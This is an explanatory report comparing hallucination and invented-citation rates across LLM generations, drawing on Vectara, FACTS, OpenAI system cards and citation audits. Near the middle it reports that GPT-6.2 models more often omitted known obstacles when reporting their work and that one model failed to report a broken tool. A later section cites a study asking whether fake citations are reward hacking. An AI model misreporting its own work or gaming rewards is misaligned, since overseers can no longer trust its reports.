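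Part of the rise probably comes from failing a whole summary for a single wrong claim, because longer summaries contain more claims. If 0.2 percent of claims were wrong, independently of one another, about 2 percent of 10-claim summaries would fail, compared with nearly 10 percent of 50-claim summaries. On the old test, most models wrote 60 to 120 words. The new test allows a 4,000-word summary of a 20,000-word article. A model that writes much longer summaries on the new test could go from 2 to 10 percent with the same error rate per claim, while a model that stays brief would hardly change.

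For 2026 models, the available figures are second-hand. CodingFleet (2026), a blog, copied these rates from Vectara's board in May 2026:

| Developer | Late 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: over 10% | GPT-5.5: 9.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: over 10% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 10.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 13.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 10.4% |

With about 7,700 articles, the margin of error on the difference between two rates near 10 percent is about 1 point, so Google's 3.2-point improvement is real, provided Vectara used the same judge and settings both times. The published figures for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are too vague to show how much their successors improved, if at all.

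Newer and larger models still don't lead. GPT-5.4 Mini had a rate of 5.5 percent, well below the full-sized GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 had 12.0 percent, higher than both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older, smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (9.8 percent). DeepSeek V4 Pro had 8.6 percent, although DeepSeek-V3.2 was close behind Flash-Lite's 3.3 percent in late 2025. None of the eleven models CodingFleet listed came near 3.3 percent.

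### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) tests a wider range of document uses than summarizing, with 1,719 examples. Each has a document of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words), a user request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. Medical texts make up 29 percent of the examples and legal texts 22 percent. The most common requests are to find a fact or to find and summarize information. The designers left out tasks that need creativity, mathematics or complex reasoning, so that a wrong answer would mainly reflect a failure to stick to the text.

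Scores are pass rates, so a high score is good here, unlike on Vectara's leaderboard.

The first version of the test began in December 2024, when an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6 percent. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a collection of scores that developers reported for their own models, later ranked a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 87.8 percent. The gain of 4.2 points is larger than the sampling margin of about 2.3 points, but it is between a small model and a large one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the direct successor to Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 85.3 percent, a gain of 1.7 points, which is within the margin.

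In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) introduced version 2, which changed only the judges and their instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 87.8 to 74.2 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 85.3 to 69.9 percent. Stricter judging accounts for most or all of both drops.

Cheng and colleagues scored 15 models on version 2. Here are eleven of them by release date, with 95 percent margins:

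| Released | Model | Score on version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 45.6% ± 2.3 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 36.2% ± 2.2 |
| May 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1% ± 2.3 |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% ± 2.0 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 54.7% ± 2.3 |
| August 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8% ± 2.4 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 69.6% ± 2.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, thinking | 61.8% ± 2.3 |
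| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 50.0% ± 2.3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% ± 2.1 |
| November 2025 | Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% ± 3.3 |

Claude Sonnet improved by 5.7 points from version 4 to 4.5, and Claude Opus by 7.3 points from version 4.1 to 4.5. Both gains are larger than sampling error, though some of Sonnet's may come from the newer model's use of thinking. Claude's scores on Vectara's old test had been flat since October 2024, which suggests that the test's short news articles were too easy to show some of the progress.

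Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, scored 5.2 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a margin of error of about 2.9 points. In the same release, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had cut errors by 55 percent on questions that need a web search and by 35 percent on questions answered from memory. A developer's best model can thus become much better at answering factual questions from a web search or from memory while getting slightly worse at keeping to a document.

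OpenAI's scores changed the most. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4.1, but three months later GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5. It also scored about 15 points lower on search questions and 12 lower on memory questions. The drop on all three suggests a common cause, such as less reasoning before each answer, more than a specific problem with documents. This is plausible because GPT-5's error rate on Vectara's old test was 3.5 points higher with minimal reasoning effort.

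Some of these changes may have little to do with unsupported claims, because evasive answers also fail. A model that became terser could lose points without inventing anything. The comparison between developers is even weaker, because OpenAI and Google each have a model on the panel of judges, while Anthropic has not had one since version 1.

### Do reasoning models add more unsupported claims?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Vectara pointed out that several of the best-known reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, had rates above 10 percent on the new test, but it didn't explain why. Those models differ from Flash-Lite in many other ways, so the list alone can't show that reasoning was the cause.

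The old test offers closer comparisons. The first two rows below compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one that the same developer released alongside it. The Gemini row also compares two separate releases, and the last two rows compare a single model at different settings.

| Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3: 3.9%, 88 words | DeepSeek-R1: 14.3%, 77 words |
| Qwen2.5-32B: 3.0%, 68 words | QwQ-32B-Preview: 16.1%, 202 words |
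| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental): 1.3%, 60 words | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 1.8%, 73 words |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 4.4%, 98 words | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking: 4.5%, 100 words |
| GPT-5, minimal effort: 4.9%, 84 words | GPT-5, high effort: 1.4%, 96 words |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ summarized far less faithfully than their non-reasoning counterparts. For Gemini and Claude, the difference is within sampling error, and more reasoning lowered GPT-5's rate of unfaithful summaries by 3.5 points, about twice the margin of error. Reasoning before answering therefore doesn't have to make a summary less faithful. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ may have done worse because of how their developers trained them to reason, which could have changed how they write.

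Longer summaries are one possible explanation for the high rates on the new test, and could account for part of QwQ's result, since its summaries were three times as long as those of Qwen2.5-32B. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote shorter summaries than DeepSeek-V3 and had almost four times its rate. A later version of R1, from May 2025, had half the original's rate (7.7 percent), although its summaries were nearly twice as long (139 words on average). Length doesn't explain the differences between developers either. Claude Opus 4.1's summaries were 1.6 times as long as Gemini 2.0 Flash's, but its rate was six times as high.

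Another possibility is that reasoning models draw more conclusions from the text. If an article gives a company's revenue for two years, a reasoning model may be more inclined to add that revenue grew by 12 percent. The source implies that claim, so it counts as supported by the definition used here if the arithmetic is right. Vectara's new instructions forbid inference, so its judge may flag the same sentence. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b did well under the old instructions, which did not mention inference, and badly under the new ones, which is consistent with this explanation. But the documents changed at the same time, so this is weak evidence.

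HHEM may also flag more errors in reasoning models' summaries because of how those models write. Its two versions gave very different results for the same Claude 2 summaries, so its verdicts depend on more than the text. Other judges rank reasoning models differently. On the FaithJudge leaderboard, which uses human-annotated examples, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had an error rate of 9.8 percent and GPT-4o had 15.9 percent. HHEM ranked them in the opposite order, with 7.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5 percent for GPT-4o. FaithJudge also covers question answering and descriptions of data, so the difference in tasks may explain some of the reversal.

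Reasoning models do not consistently score lower than other models on FACTS version 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both reasoning models, are among the top scorers, but o3 and o4-mini, which also reason, have the two lowest scores. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, scores in between. The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* tested 37 models in Chinese, and GPT-5 in thinking mode came first, ahead of all 20 general-purpose models. That ranking combines faithfulness with factual accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about summaries.

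The most likely explanation from this evidence is that some reasoning models write less faithful summaries, or at least summaries that HHEM scores lower, and that the new test's length and ban on inference widen the gap. To separate the causes, a tester could run one model on the new articles with reasoning on and off, fix the length of the summaries, and have people sort the flagged claims into contradictions, outside facts and valid inferences. If most were valid inferences, the 10 percent rates would mainly measure how often models break the ban on inference.

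### How much does the length of the document matter?

Vectara divided the new articles into ten groups by length and found that hallucination rates generally rose with length. Rates were also consistently higher for complex articles than for simple ones.

However, summaries are limited to a percentage of the article's length, so longer articles allow longer summaries. Those would fail more often even if each claim were just as reliable. The judge also has more text to search. Measuring the error rate per claim, with people checking the claims at each article length, would show whether the models get worse as articles get longer.

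Summary length doesn't affect tests that ask for something a long document doesn't contain. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani asked models for a figure missing from the target document and recorded whether they invented one. The test has 204 questions and puts large blocks of text at the beginning, middle and end of the context window, the text a model can take in at once. In the August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 averaged 98.1 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4 percent. With 204 questions, the first two are effectively tied and Opus is clearly behind. Claude Fable 5 scored 100 percent, but it ran as an agent, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others.

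These averages show that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely make up a missing number even in a very long input, although HHEM flags about a tenth of their summaries. Declining to give one absent figure is easier than writing hundreds of words in which every claim has to match the source. The averages don't show how quickly performance declines as documents get longer.

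## Do the developers' own tests show fewer errors when models can search?

When a model can search the web, it picks its own sources, and developers usually test its answers by checking whether the claims are true. In OpenAI's tests, newer models mostly made fewer false claims than the models they replaced. The clearest drop came in August 2025, when GPT-5 with reasoning made false claims at about a third of o3's rate. OpenAI has changed its tests since then, so its results don't form one continuous series from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2.

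These tests measure factual accuracy, not faithfulness, so a model that accurately repeats a web page's error is marked wrong. A falling error rate could therefore come from better knowledge, a better choice of pages or more faithful reading of them, and the published rates don't separate these causes.

### Ordinary ChatGPT prompts

A system card is a report on a model's safety and testing that its developer publishes at launch. For the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI tested four models on prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing turned on:

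| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 main are the fast models, while o3 and GPT-5 thinking reason before they answer. From o3 to GPT-5 thinking, the rate of incorrect claims fell by 65 percent and the share of answers with a major error fell by 78 percent. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 main, the declines were smaller, at 26 and 44 percent. Reasoning alone can't explain GPT-5 thinking's low rate, because o3 also reasons and did no better than GPT-4o.

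A model can make fewer errors by saying less, so the last column matters. It also gives a rough estimate of the number of wrong claims per answer. o3's 7.7 correct claims were 87.3 percent of its total, so its average answer had about 8.8 claims, 1.1 of them wrong. The same calculation gives GPT-5 thinking 7.5 claims, 0.3 of them wrong. GPT-5 thinking therefore made 0.5 fewer correct claims per answer than o3, and more than two-thirds fewer wrong ones. Saying less accounted for more of the reduction in errors for GPT-5 main, which made 13 percent fewer correct claims per answer than GPT-4o.

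The number of answers with a major error fell slightly faster than the number of wrong claims, so the remaining errors were no more serious on average. Per 100 answers, o3 made about 112 wrong claims and GPT-5 thinking made about 34. Answers with a major error fell from 22 with o3 to 5 with GPT-5 thinking.

The choice of prompts also has a large effect. OpenAI ran o3 and four other models, again with browsing, on three public sets of prompts that ask for long factual answers. Their error rates were all between 0.6 and 5.7 percent, so o3's was less than half the 12.7 percent it had on ChatGPT traffic. People ask ChatGPT about many things that are harder to check or to find than the topics in a public test, so the lower rates are weak evidence about everyday use.

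### Two different rates for GPT-5

OpenAI published new figures with GPT-5.2. The website Aigazine reported them second-hand, and the table sets them beside the original figures for GPT-5 thinking:

| Model | Card | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 thinking | GPT-5.2 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 thinking | GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
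| GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

If Aigazine copied the figures correctly, GPT-5 thinking's rate of incorrect claims fell to a quarter of its earlier level between the two system cards, while its share of answers with a major error rose by half. OpenAI may have tested a later version of the model, but a change in how it measured errors is the likelier explanation, because an improved model would be unlikely to get better on one measure and worse on the other.

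An answer with a major error contains at least one wrong claim. If 7.3 percent of answers have a major error but only 1.1 percent of claims are wrong, the average answer must contain at least 6.6 claims. At the earlier length of about 7.5 claims, 100 answers would contain only about 8 wrong claims, and nearly all of them would have to be major. In the first card, 100 answers contained about 34 wrong claims, but only 5 of the answers had a major error. OpenAI may have since stopped counting small errors, divided answers into many more claims, or used prompts that led to longer answers.

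If you combine the two cards using the first column, the figure falls from 4.5 percent for GPT-5 to 0.8 percent for GPT-5.2, a drop of more than 80 percent. Within the GPT-5.2 card, it falls from 1.1 to 0.8 percent, which could be an improvement of anywhere from 19 to 35 percent because the figures are rounded.

GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures. It also scored lower than GPT-5 on supplied documents, search and memory in Google DeepMind's FACTS tests, which use different questions and judges. The decline appears in two developers' tests, so it is probably real. GPT-5.2 reversed it on OpenAI's test.

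### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI later turned to harder cases. The test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors, with identifying details removed. It has two metrics:

- whether the new answer contains any error
- whether it repeats the specific error that the user flagged

The two metrics can give different results. Suppose a user flagged an answer for saying that the Eiffel Tower's permit ran for 30 years. A new model that gives the correct 20 years but gets the opening date wrong avoids the flagged error but still fails the first metric.

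OpenAI warns that these error rates should be much higher than those in ordinary use, because the test uses conversations in which a model has already made an error. The test also covers only errors that users noticed and reported, so it is more likely to include a false date in a topic the user knows well than a subtle misreading of a web page the user never opened.

The second metric can improve without any progress, because a model that made an error by chance may not repeat it. So testers have to collect new answers from both the old and the new model. Even then, if GPT-5.6 Sol wrote some of the flagged answers, the test would cover more of that model's weaknesses than GPT-6 Astra's.

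Subject to those limits, the reported results all favour the newer models. Some come from OpenAI announcements reported by other outlets. techyes, copying a report by The Verge, gives two results for GPT-5.5 Instant, which was then ChatGPT's new default model. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) gives one for an August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Newer model | Older model | Prompts | Reported change |
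|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes questions, including medicine, law and finance | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Not named | Conversations flagged by users | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August update | GPT-5.5 Instant | OpenAI's own evaluation | About 68% fewer answers with a factual error |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Conversations flagged by users | "Substantially fewer" factual errors |

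A percentage reduction doesn't show how common errors still are. A cut of 37.3 percent could take an error rate from 20 to 12.5 percent or from 2 to 1.25 percent, and the answers would need much more checking in the first case.

It would also be wrong to multiply the rows together to get a combined reduction of about 80 percent, because the 37.3 percent reduction counts claims and the 68 percent reduction counts answers. The August update also made GPT-5.6 Sol's answers shorter, which lowers the share of answers with an error even if each claim is no more reliable. This may account for some of the 68 percent reduction.

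OpenAI found that Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol was largest at the fastest settings, where the models reason very little. So people who use ChatGPT for quick answers may notice more improvement than those who already let the older model think for a long time. In the card's description of the test, OpenAI doesn't state whether the models could search, so the result is weaker evidence about answers with sources than the 2025 figures, which came from models with browsing.

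OpenAI kept the test for its next releases. It appears in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update of 7 October, and in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra and came out on 26 October. The launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, advertised "a significant step up on factuality and coding".

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through seven highlights from the opening of November's GPT-6.2 card. They mostly concern security, oversight and misuse, and none is about factual errors. The closest is that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That is a failure of honesty about the model's own actions, which could become more common even as the model makes fewer false claims about the world.

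### The changing score for GPT-6 Astra

The best-known hallucination rate for Astra comes from a different test. In the launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a table lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which a lower score is better. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the post to show how the scores changed:

| Time (US Eastern) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol's rate divided by Astra's |
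|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% | 2.9 |
| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% | 4.7 |
| 4 September, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% | 2.9 |

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. The spokesperson said the company had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available model's performance. This explanation is plausible, but a few points is about as large as Astra's entire rate. Both models' rates also fell together and then returned to exactly their first values, which looks more like a switch between two set-ups than random variation.

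Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. That number would help readers judge OpenAI's explanation. If the test had 300 items, two separate runs could easily differ by 2.2 points by chance, because the 95 percent margin on the difference would be about 2.8 points. With 5,000 items, the margin would be about 0.7 points, and chance could not explain the change. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late revisions but wanted companies to report what had changed.

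Astra had a lower error rate than GPT-5.6 Sol in every version. The gap barely changed, from 8.0 points at first to 7.4 in the revised table, but the ratio of Sol's rate to Astra's rose from about three to almost five because Astra's rate was so low to begin with. When models make few errors, "three times fewer" and "five times fewer" can describe nearly the same result.

The benchmark may measure errors that models make about their own capabilities rather than errors about the world. OpenAI lists it under alignment, next to tests of whether a model respects restrictions. In the same post, OpenAI claims that Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate its own capabilities, which matches the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2. If that claim is based on this benchmark, a typical error would be claiming to have a tool that the model lacks. In a related test in the system card, the search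 tool was broken, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to report this ten times as often as Astra.

Astra's 4.2 percent and GPT-5 thinking's 4.5 percent from 2025 probably measure different things, so it would be a mistake to chart them side by side. Doing so would suggest that OpenAI had made almost no progress in a year.

### Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic and Google

According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead measures errors about the world (factual hallucinations) separately from errors about the material given to the model (input hallucinations). It also tests whether the model accepts false premises or gives in to pressure. Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every honesty measure. This supports the view that newer models make fewer errors, but it doesn't show how Claude compares with GPT.

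Outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's test on user-flagged conversations because the conversations are private. Even if OpenAI tested Claude and Gemini on them, the comparison would be unfair, because the test consists of questions on which OpenAI's models failed. A rival with different weaknesses would look better than it is.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. In the GPT-5 card, o3 had a slightly smaller share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o but a slightly larger share of answers with a major error. If two companies each published a different one of these measures, readers could not tell which company's model was more accurate, even if both had used the same prompts.

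OpenAI compares its models with Anthropic's on BrowseComp, a public test of finding hard-to-locate facts on the web. In the launch post, it reports scores of 91.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8 percent for Claude Opus 5, 90.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4 percent for Claude Fable 5. Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol is only 1.1 points. The scores measure how often a model finds the right answer, not how many false claims it makes along the way. Each is the model's best result at any level of reasoning effort, and Forlini notes that OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards instead of running the tests itself. Small differences between companies could therefore come from the search tools or settings.

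Google's FACTS search test, on which Gemini 3 Pro did much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, removes one of these differences by giving every model the same search engine. This makes it easier to tell how well the models themselves search and read. But ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use the search tools that each company provides, so the models could rank differently in those products.

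## Do newer models invent fewer references when they write from memory?

The best models of 2026 invent far fewer references than the models of 2023, but they still often invent them when working without web search. On one set of biomedical passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo invented 61 percent of the references it was asked for, and GPT-5.5 invented 15 percent. Progress has been uneven, and at least one small model did worse than its predecessor. Over the same years, invented references became more common in published papers because many more people were using AI to write papers.

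### Why references are easy to invent

A reference usually lists authors, title, journal, year and perhaps a DOI (a permanent code for a publication). A model without search predicts each of these fields as it predicts any other text. If a user asks for papers on corrosion in wrought-iron towers, the model can easily produce a title with the right vocabulary, some common surnames and the name of a real engineering journal. Producing a combination that belongs to an actual paper is much harder. Training reinforces the details of a famous paper many times because they appear in thousands of reference lists. A rarely cited paper may appear in only a few, so the model fills the gaps with patterns learned from other papers.

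In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) measured which fields of a reference models get wrong. They had nine open models write 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics, then checked each field against OpenAlex, a public index of scholarly works. Author names were the least accurate field for every model. When asked for 15 references at a time, Qwen2.5-32B got the title right in 40 percent of them, the author names in 13 percent and every field in 8 percent.

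One likely reason is that an author list contains several names, so the model has more chances to make a mistake. Models also tend to replace rare names with common ones. In an example from Szeider (2026), *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, a model changed "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad" even though it could search the web.

Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect errors from Qwen2.5-32B's internal activity. A classifier trained on one field of a reference, such as the title, worked well for that field but performed close to chance on the others. The model therefore doesn't seem to have a single internal signal for an invented reference, and a model that gets better at titles may not get better at author names.

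### Small models, 2023 to 2025

The early evidence comes from GPT models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports that Walters and Wilder checked 636 references by hand in 2023 and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 18 percent. Szeider reports that Agrawal and colleagues found error rates of over 70 percent for GPT-3 and under 50 percent for GPT-4.

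Naser's own audit, from March 2026, covers ten newer models. Naser asked each model to list at least eight papers on each of 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language AI, and to cite only papers it was confident existed. One version of the prompt asked for recent work and another for seminal work, and Naser ran each version three times.

Software then looked up each reference in three databases and scored the best match from 0 to 100, with 60 percent of the weight on the title and 20 percent each on authors and year. The main results count anything below 80 as invented. Naser also reports a looser count, which treats only scores below 65 as invented. Two pairs of models allow a comparison between generations:

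| Model | References | Invented (score below 80) | Invented (score below 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The looser count is probably closer to the share of works that don't exist. Naser used a model with web search to check 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and the model found that 71 were real. Most references in that band are therefore real papers with some details wrong. The GPT rate fell 44 percent by the looser count and 75 percent by the main one. The Haiku rate rose by both counts.

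Some of GPT-5-mini's improvement may come from writing fewer references from memory. In the audit's second task, models picked five papers from a list of real ones. The rates in the table appear to include those picks, because models invented 74.1 percent of recent references and 55.0 percent of seminal ones, both well above the overall rate of 42 percent.

Judging by the number of responses, each model received 606 requests of each kind. A model that met the minimum every time would write about 4,850 references from memory and pick about 3,030 from lists, for a total of 7,880, which is close to GPT-4o-mini's. If GPT-5-mini also picked the minimum from lists every time, it wrote only about 525 references from memory, and the 406 that failed the check would be 77 percent of those. The same calculation gives 74 percent for GPT-4o-mini. In that case, GPT-5-mini mostly stopped writing references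 from memory, and the ones it did write were no more reliable than GPT-4o-mini's. If it instead wrote fewer references in both tasks, more of the improvement is real.

Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained the GPT-5 models to cite only when confident. Naser also offers three possible reasons for Haiku's decline: training for caution may have had side effects on citing, changes to the training data may have removed bibliographic details, or Anthropic may not have tested this ability during development. The audit doesn't show which is correct. Haiku 4.5 produced about as many unmatched references as Haiku 3.5 (3,885 and 3,781) but a quarter fewer real ones, which fits a loss of knowledge better than a greater tendency to invent references.

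Naser left out the largest models and those that specialize in reasoning, so these pairs say little about the best models of their time.

### Larger models, to May 2026

A better comparison across generations comes from Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to supply it without web search. A reference counts as invented if its title matches no paper in four indexes. These are the results for some OpenAI and Anthropic models:

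| Released | Model | Invented | Declined to answer | Real paper with a working identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.2% | 0.1% | 24.2% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 35.9% | 0.0% | 47.1% |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 38.1% | 0.1% | 44.1% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 36.4% | 0.5% | 52.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 14.5% | 0.2% | 75.8% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 53.5% | 0.0% | 35.4% |
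| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 2.6% | 76.6% |
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.7% | 14.9% | 34.3% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.5% | 0.3% | 77.6% |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.2% | 52.1% | 34.8% |

OpenAI's rate fell in two steps, with almost no change between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than Claude 3 Haiku, even when only answered requests are counted (38 percent invented). Naser compared Haiku 4.5 with a different predecessor on different subjects, so the two results don't contradict each other. Haiku 4.5 also did much worse than Sonnet 4.5, a larger model released a month earlier, so a small model's results can't be assumed to hold for a large one from the same generation.

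Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest rate because it declined more than half the requests. It invented 21.3 percent of the references it did supply, a slightly higher share than Opus 4.6. Per 100 requests, Opus 4.8 gave about 8 fewer invented references than Opus 4.6 but also about 43 fewer real ones. If it had mainly declined the requests it would have got wrong, its remaining answers should have been more reliable. With only 69 passages, small differences in these rates may be due to chance, but the drop in real references is too large to be explained that way.

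Newer models also describe real papers more accurately. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 named real papers equally often, but Sonnet got the authors right for 29 percent of those papers and Opus for 79 percent. The typical error was a correct first author followed by invented coauthors. Opus 4.6 got every field right in 54.6 percent of its responses, the best result of any model.

The passages were harder than average. In 50 of the 69, the missing reference was a fabrication that had appeared in print, so there may have been no well-known paper that fitted the passage.

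The newest models in this test predate GPT-6 Astra, and reports from later in the year are more optimistic. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study in which the newest models almost never invented references. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) of 28 November carried a headline that such references "may be a thing of the past". That would be a large improvement in a few months on GPT-5.5's 14.5 percent, unless the newer models could search or were asked for better-known works.

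### Differences between fields

A model that gives reliable references in one subject can be nearly useless in another. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science and checked about 332,000 of them by title. Overall, DeepSeek-V3.1 invented the smallest share, 14 percent, and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B the largest, 95 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 invented 22 percent, GPT-5 51 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59 percent and Grok 4 Fast 80 percent.

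The average share of invented references across models ranged from 29 percent in computational linguistics to 80 percent in digital libraries. Claude Sonnet 4 invented 97 percent of its references in digital libraries, although its overall rate was among the lowest. The supposed publication date mattered even more. Models invented 28 percent of the references they dated to 2000 and 99 percent of those they dated to 2025. Few of the models could have had work from 2025 in their training data.

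GPT-5's 51 percent is surprisingly high next to the 11 percent for the smaller GPT-5-mini in Naser's audit. This may be partly because Xu and colleagues required 10, 20 or 30 references per request, so a model couldn't stop when it ran out of papers it knew. Chen and colleagues found that longer lists are less accurate. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct got 55 percent of titles right when asked for 5 references and 34 percent when asked for 15. Xu and colleagues saw no consistent effect between 10 and 30 references, perhaps because most models had already run out of papers they knew by the tenth.

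They also tested whether models can recognize bad references. Each model judged 100 references from published papers, half of them valid, with online search on. Average accuracy was 38 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The models accepted just over half of the invalid references and rejected 70 percent of the valid ones. Baidu's ERNIE scored highest, at 56 percent, because it rejected almost every reference.

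Automatic checking can still work. Chen and colleagues' procedure, which combined OpenAlex with a newer model searching the web, agreed with two experts on 93 percent of 200 labels. But asking a model whether its own references are real, without checking further, is still a poor idea.

### Does training encourage invention?

After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) used 900 questions about law, science and medicine to compare open models before and after this post-training. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8 to 56.7 percent. Asking for citations also raised the rate by 48 percentage points more in the post-trained models than in the models without post-training.

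One possible cause is that post-training rewards answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi trained a program to choose between answers using surface features of their citations, without checking whether the cited works existed. It chose the post-trained models' answers 86 percent of the time, mainly because they had more citations. Human raters who don't check references might do the same. But post-trained models may just be better at following an instruction to cite. Naboulsi concludes that the reward explanation is possible but unproven.

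Naser found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that told the models not to cite papers. Naser inferred that asking for citations causes models to invent them, but the result mostly shows that the models followed the instruction.

### What this shows about faithfulness

These tests give the model no source, so they measure whether it knows bibliographic details and whether it abstains when it doesn't. They cover only part of citation accuracy, because a real paper may not support the claim it is cited for. Topaz and colleagues did not check for that support.

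Models invent far fewer references when they can see the records. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose papers to cite from records in the prompt, and every model cited works outside the list at most 1.2 percent of the time in the first round. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 0.36 percent of the time, compared with its 32.7 percent in the biomedical test. A high rate of invented references from memory is therefore weak evidence that a model will misreport a document in its prompt.

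### Invented references in published papers

Invented references have reached court filings and government reports, but they are easiest to count in scientific papers. Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences and reviewed every suspicious reference by hand. Each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76 and 0.98 percent of papers had at least one invalid reference. In 2025, the share rose to 1.61 percent.

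AI did not cause all of these. Sixteen papers cited a real paper, AugMix, under the same wrong title, which probably came from a website's "cite" button. The rate before 2023 roughly shows how many errors people make without AI.

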